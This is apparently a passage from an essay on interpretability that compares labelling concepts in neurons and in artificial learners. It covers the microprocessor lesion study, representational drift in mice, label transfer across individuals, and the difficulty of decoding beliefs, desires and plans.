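The choice of test pictures also limits discovery. With one concept per picture, 1,000 pictures cover at most 5% of 20,000 concepts, or 0.1% of a million entries. The machine could easily process more pictures, but somebody has to choose them, and they won't test for concepts they haven't thought of. An observer could avoid choosing by running large amounts of ordinary text and video through the learner. A concept that appears in one input per million would then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million inputs. The observer would still have to notice the activity and work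 out what caused it, which might be impossible from one example. If the learner had invented the concept itself, there might be no word for it.

To confirm a label causally, researchers must show that changing the labelled unit or direction changes the learner's behaviour as the label predicts, including in new situations. Exact interventions avoid the spreading currents that complicate the face studies, and researchers can trace the wiring to see which later units receive a signal. This helps them distinguish information the learner uses from information that is merely present. But several explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a network has a unique mechanistic explanation, and recommends that researchers consider uniqueness when they claim to have found an explanation.

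### Donkey Kong on a fully recorded chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscience methods can achieve with full access to a system. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it started up three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*). They had the complete wiring and the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Engineers already understand this chip, so they could check their results against how it actually works.

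They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. An experimenter might call some of these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but they perform simple operations, such as addition, that only some of the games happened to need.

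Tuning curves were just as misleading. The researchers treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

Looking for patterns without labels did somewhat better. The team reduced the chip's activity during *Space Invaders* to six patterns and compared them with 25 known signals. Some patterns matched the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip really uses these signals, but finding them does not explain how it fetches an instruction or adds two numbers.

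The chip differs from a learner with human concepts in that it uses the same adders for every game, and the ape in *Donkey Kong* exists only as numbers that the program keeps in memory. Failing to find an ape among the transistors is therefore weak evidence that an observer would fail to find one in a network trained to recognise apes. Observers did find a unit for Spider-Man in CLIP. The three games were also poor tests. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Someone studying an artificial learner could design such tests once they had some idea of what its operations were.

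The result is more worrying for causal confirmation. Removing any one of the *Donkey Kong* transistors eliminated one behaviour and left the other two intact. With only three behaviours to compare, this is weak evidence of what the transistor does. A unit that seems to matter only for recognising Aniston might likewise perform some general operation that recognising the other test pictures did not require.

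Körding now argues for studying the brain by building up from its parts. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) write that there are so many possible hypotheses about the brain that almost all are wrong. They propose starting with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers would stimulate its neurons, record the effects on all the others, and combine the measurements into a simulation. They could then test the simulation by, for example, disabling the same ion channel in it and in a real worm.

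This would be a great advance in studying the worm, but the engineers of an artificial learner already have what their plan would provide. They know how every unit responds to its inputs, and they can simulate the learner perfectly by running it. Jonas and Kording also had a perfect simulation of the chip. They could use it to predict what would happen when they removed a transistor, but those predictions didn't show what the transistor was for.

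### Labels that go out of date

Even a correct label for a neuron may not stay correct, because neurons in many parts of the brain change their tuning over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Researchers call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the mice's parietal cortex gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to most, so a decoder fitted on one day was less accurate on days further from it.

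*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists similar findings from the hippocampus, the olfactory, auditory and visual cortex of mice, and the motor cortex of macaques. Neurons drift at different rates, and *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* notes that some keep their tuning for days. Some apparent drift may also come from changes in the animal's behaviour. If a mouse looks at a different part of the same picture each day, its neurons will respond differently even if their tuning has not changed.

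In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) followed drift on a much larger scale. Six mice walked around a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days, each attached to a robotic microscope that moved with it along a fixed route. The team identified more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex. They divided the maze into 36 positions and compared the population's activity at each position across sessions.

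| Comparison between sessions | Neighbouring sessions | Sessions furthest apart |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the same neurons at the same position (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Pattern of similarities between the 36 positions (correlation) | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The neurons that were active at a given position changed almost completely, but positions that produced similar activity at the start still did so at the end. When the team rotated one session's activity to match another's as closely as possible, the average correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.98. This increase adds little to the evidence in the second row of the table, because with hundreds or thousands of neurons and only 36 positions, some rotation will match any two sets of patterns that have the same geometry.

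The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of pure drift. The researchers moved the reward from one side of the maze to the other after the tenth session, and they could match only about half the neurons between any two sessions. Mistaken matches would look like drift. But the correlation fell steadily, by about a tenth per session, and continued to fall after the researchers accounted for changes in the mice's movements.

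Nobody knows whether concept cells drift in this way. Patients don't keep their electrodes long enough for researchers to see whether a Jennifer Aniston cell still responds to her a year later.

It is also unclear how the brain copes with drift. Behaviour can stay the same if downstream neurons adjust their connections as the code rotates. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* explores whether regularities in the drift also help. An outside observer's decoder doesn't adjust on its own, so the observer would need to refit it regularly.

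An artificial learner would not drift if its engineers stopped it from learning. If it had to keep learning, they could save a copy every day, run the same inputs through each copy, and use the responses to transfer the labels from one copy to the next. This would work well for a code that only rotated. But learning also changes the code's geometry, which a rotation cannot undo, so it is harder to correct for. For example, when a patient links a relative with the Eiffel Tower, the two concepts come to share more cells.

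### From one individual to another

Labelling a new learner would take much less work if the labels from the last one still applied. Between copies of the same trained system, they would apply perfectly until the copies began to learn different things. But brains aren't copies of one another, and neither are separately trained networks. Different versions of CLIP, for instance, did not all have units for the same people.

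The overall pattern of a population's activity may be similar across brains even when the labels on individual neurons don't carry over. In all six of Peters and colleagues' mice, the population's activity traced a similar saddle-shaped curve as the animal went round the maze. This is only modest evidence, because the mice all walked the same route and the team fitted a linear map from each mouse's curve to a reference mouse's before comparing them. Such a map can stretch and skew a curve as well as rotate it, which makes different shapes look more alike.

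If two learners shared the same geometry, labelling one learner's concepts could make it much easier to label the other's. Suppose one learner's 20,000 concepts are all labelled and their activity patterns span 100 dimensions, and a second learner's patterns are an exact rotation of the first's. An observer who identified 100 suitable concepts in the second learner could work out the rotation and use it to label the other 19,900. For this, 1,000 test pictures would be more than enough.

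Real maps match far less well. Bilingual patients' maps of English and Spanish words were similar but not identical, and in Yan and Hayden's recordings the distances between nouns correlated only weakly from one story to another. With such a loose match, an observer might be able to tell that a word names an animal, but not whether it means dog or cat.

Matching two maps without any known concepts is riskier still, because a symmetrical map fits in more than one way. The curve from the figure-8 maze had the same left-right symmetry as the maze, so an observer with no labels could easily mistake the left loop for the right one. Some concepts also have no counterpart in the other map, such as one patient's aunt or a concept that only one learner has invented.

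Labels on single units are most likely to transfer between systems that share axes as well as geometry. Yang and colleagues found response types that recurred across mice, and Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across brains and networks. Neither result shows that a learner's thousands of rarer concepts would have matching units.

### What the learner does with its concepts

An observer who could name every active concept still would not know what the learner was thinking. If "poison", "tea" and "neighbour" are active together, the learner may be planning a murder, trying to prevent one or following a detective story. Similarly, the cell that responded to a tie while a patient compared it with a strawberry showed that the patient had a tie in mind, but not whether the patient thought the tie was bigger or wanted to buy it.

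A list of the concepts in a thought leaves out, among other things, who does what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts. With 20,000 concepts there are 8 trillion ordered combinations of three, so nobody could collect examples of each. An observer would need to find how the learner marks roles such as biter and bitten, then check that the marking works for new combinations. Cai and colleagues found neurons that track words' grammatical relations, which suggests that brains carry some such information.

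The same thought can also be a belief or a wish. Byrnes's *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (2026) stresses that beliefs and desires are different things in the human brain. Someone can want sunshine and expect rain. To find a direction for wanting sunshine, an observer would need cases covering all four combinations of wanting sun or rain and expecting sun or rain. A decoder fitted only on cases where the learner expected what it wanted might detect expectation instead. A good test would be to fit the decoder on cases where the learner expects sun and try it on cases where the learner expects rain.

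The monkey experiments did not separate expecting a drink from wanting it. Bernardi and colleagues decoded whether a correct response would earn a drink, but a thirsty monkey that expects a drink also wants it. Experimenters could separate the two by varying the monkey's thirst independently of the reward. With an artificial learner, they could vary the reward in training, but they might not know what the learner came to want as a result. They would then have no reliable labels for fitting a decoder of what it wants.

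A learner that generates plans and predicts how well they will work must represent many plans that it never carries out, so detecting a plan is not enough to predict an action. The observer would also need to find what marks a plan as chosen. With full access, the observer can test a supposed plan by saving the learner's state, replacing "tea" with "coffee" in the plan, and running the learner again. If the learner now reaches for the coffee, the observer has found something that guides its actions. If it only describes the event differently, the observer may have found a thought about the plan rather than the plan itself.

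Byrnes believes that the brain already does a limited kind of reading on itself. He argues that specific activity in a person's learned world-model can trigger reward, even though nobody labelled it. For example, imagining a friend's disapproval can be unpleasant even when no one is there. If he is right, the steering subsystem evolved to respond to concepts that could not have been specified in advance. But this is closer to decoding than to unlabelled discovery, because the steering subsystem would need only the few signals relevant to its drives. It could detect that a thought is about disapproval without identifying the friend.
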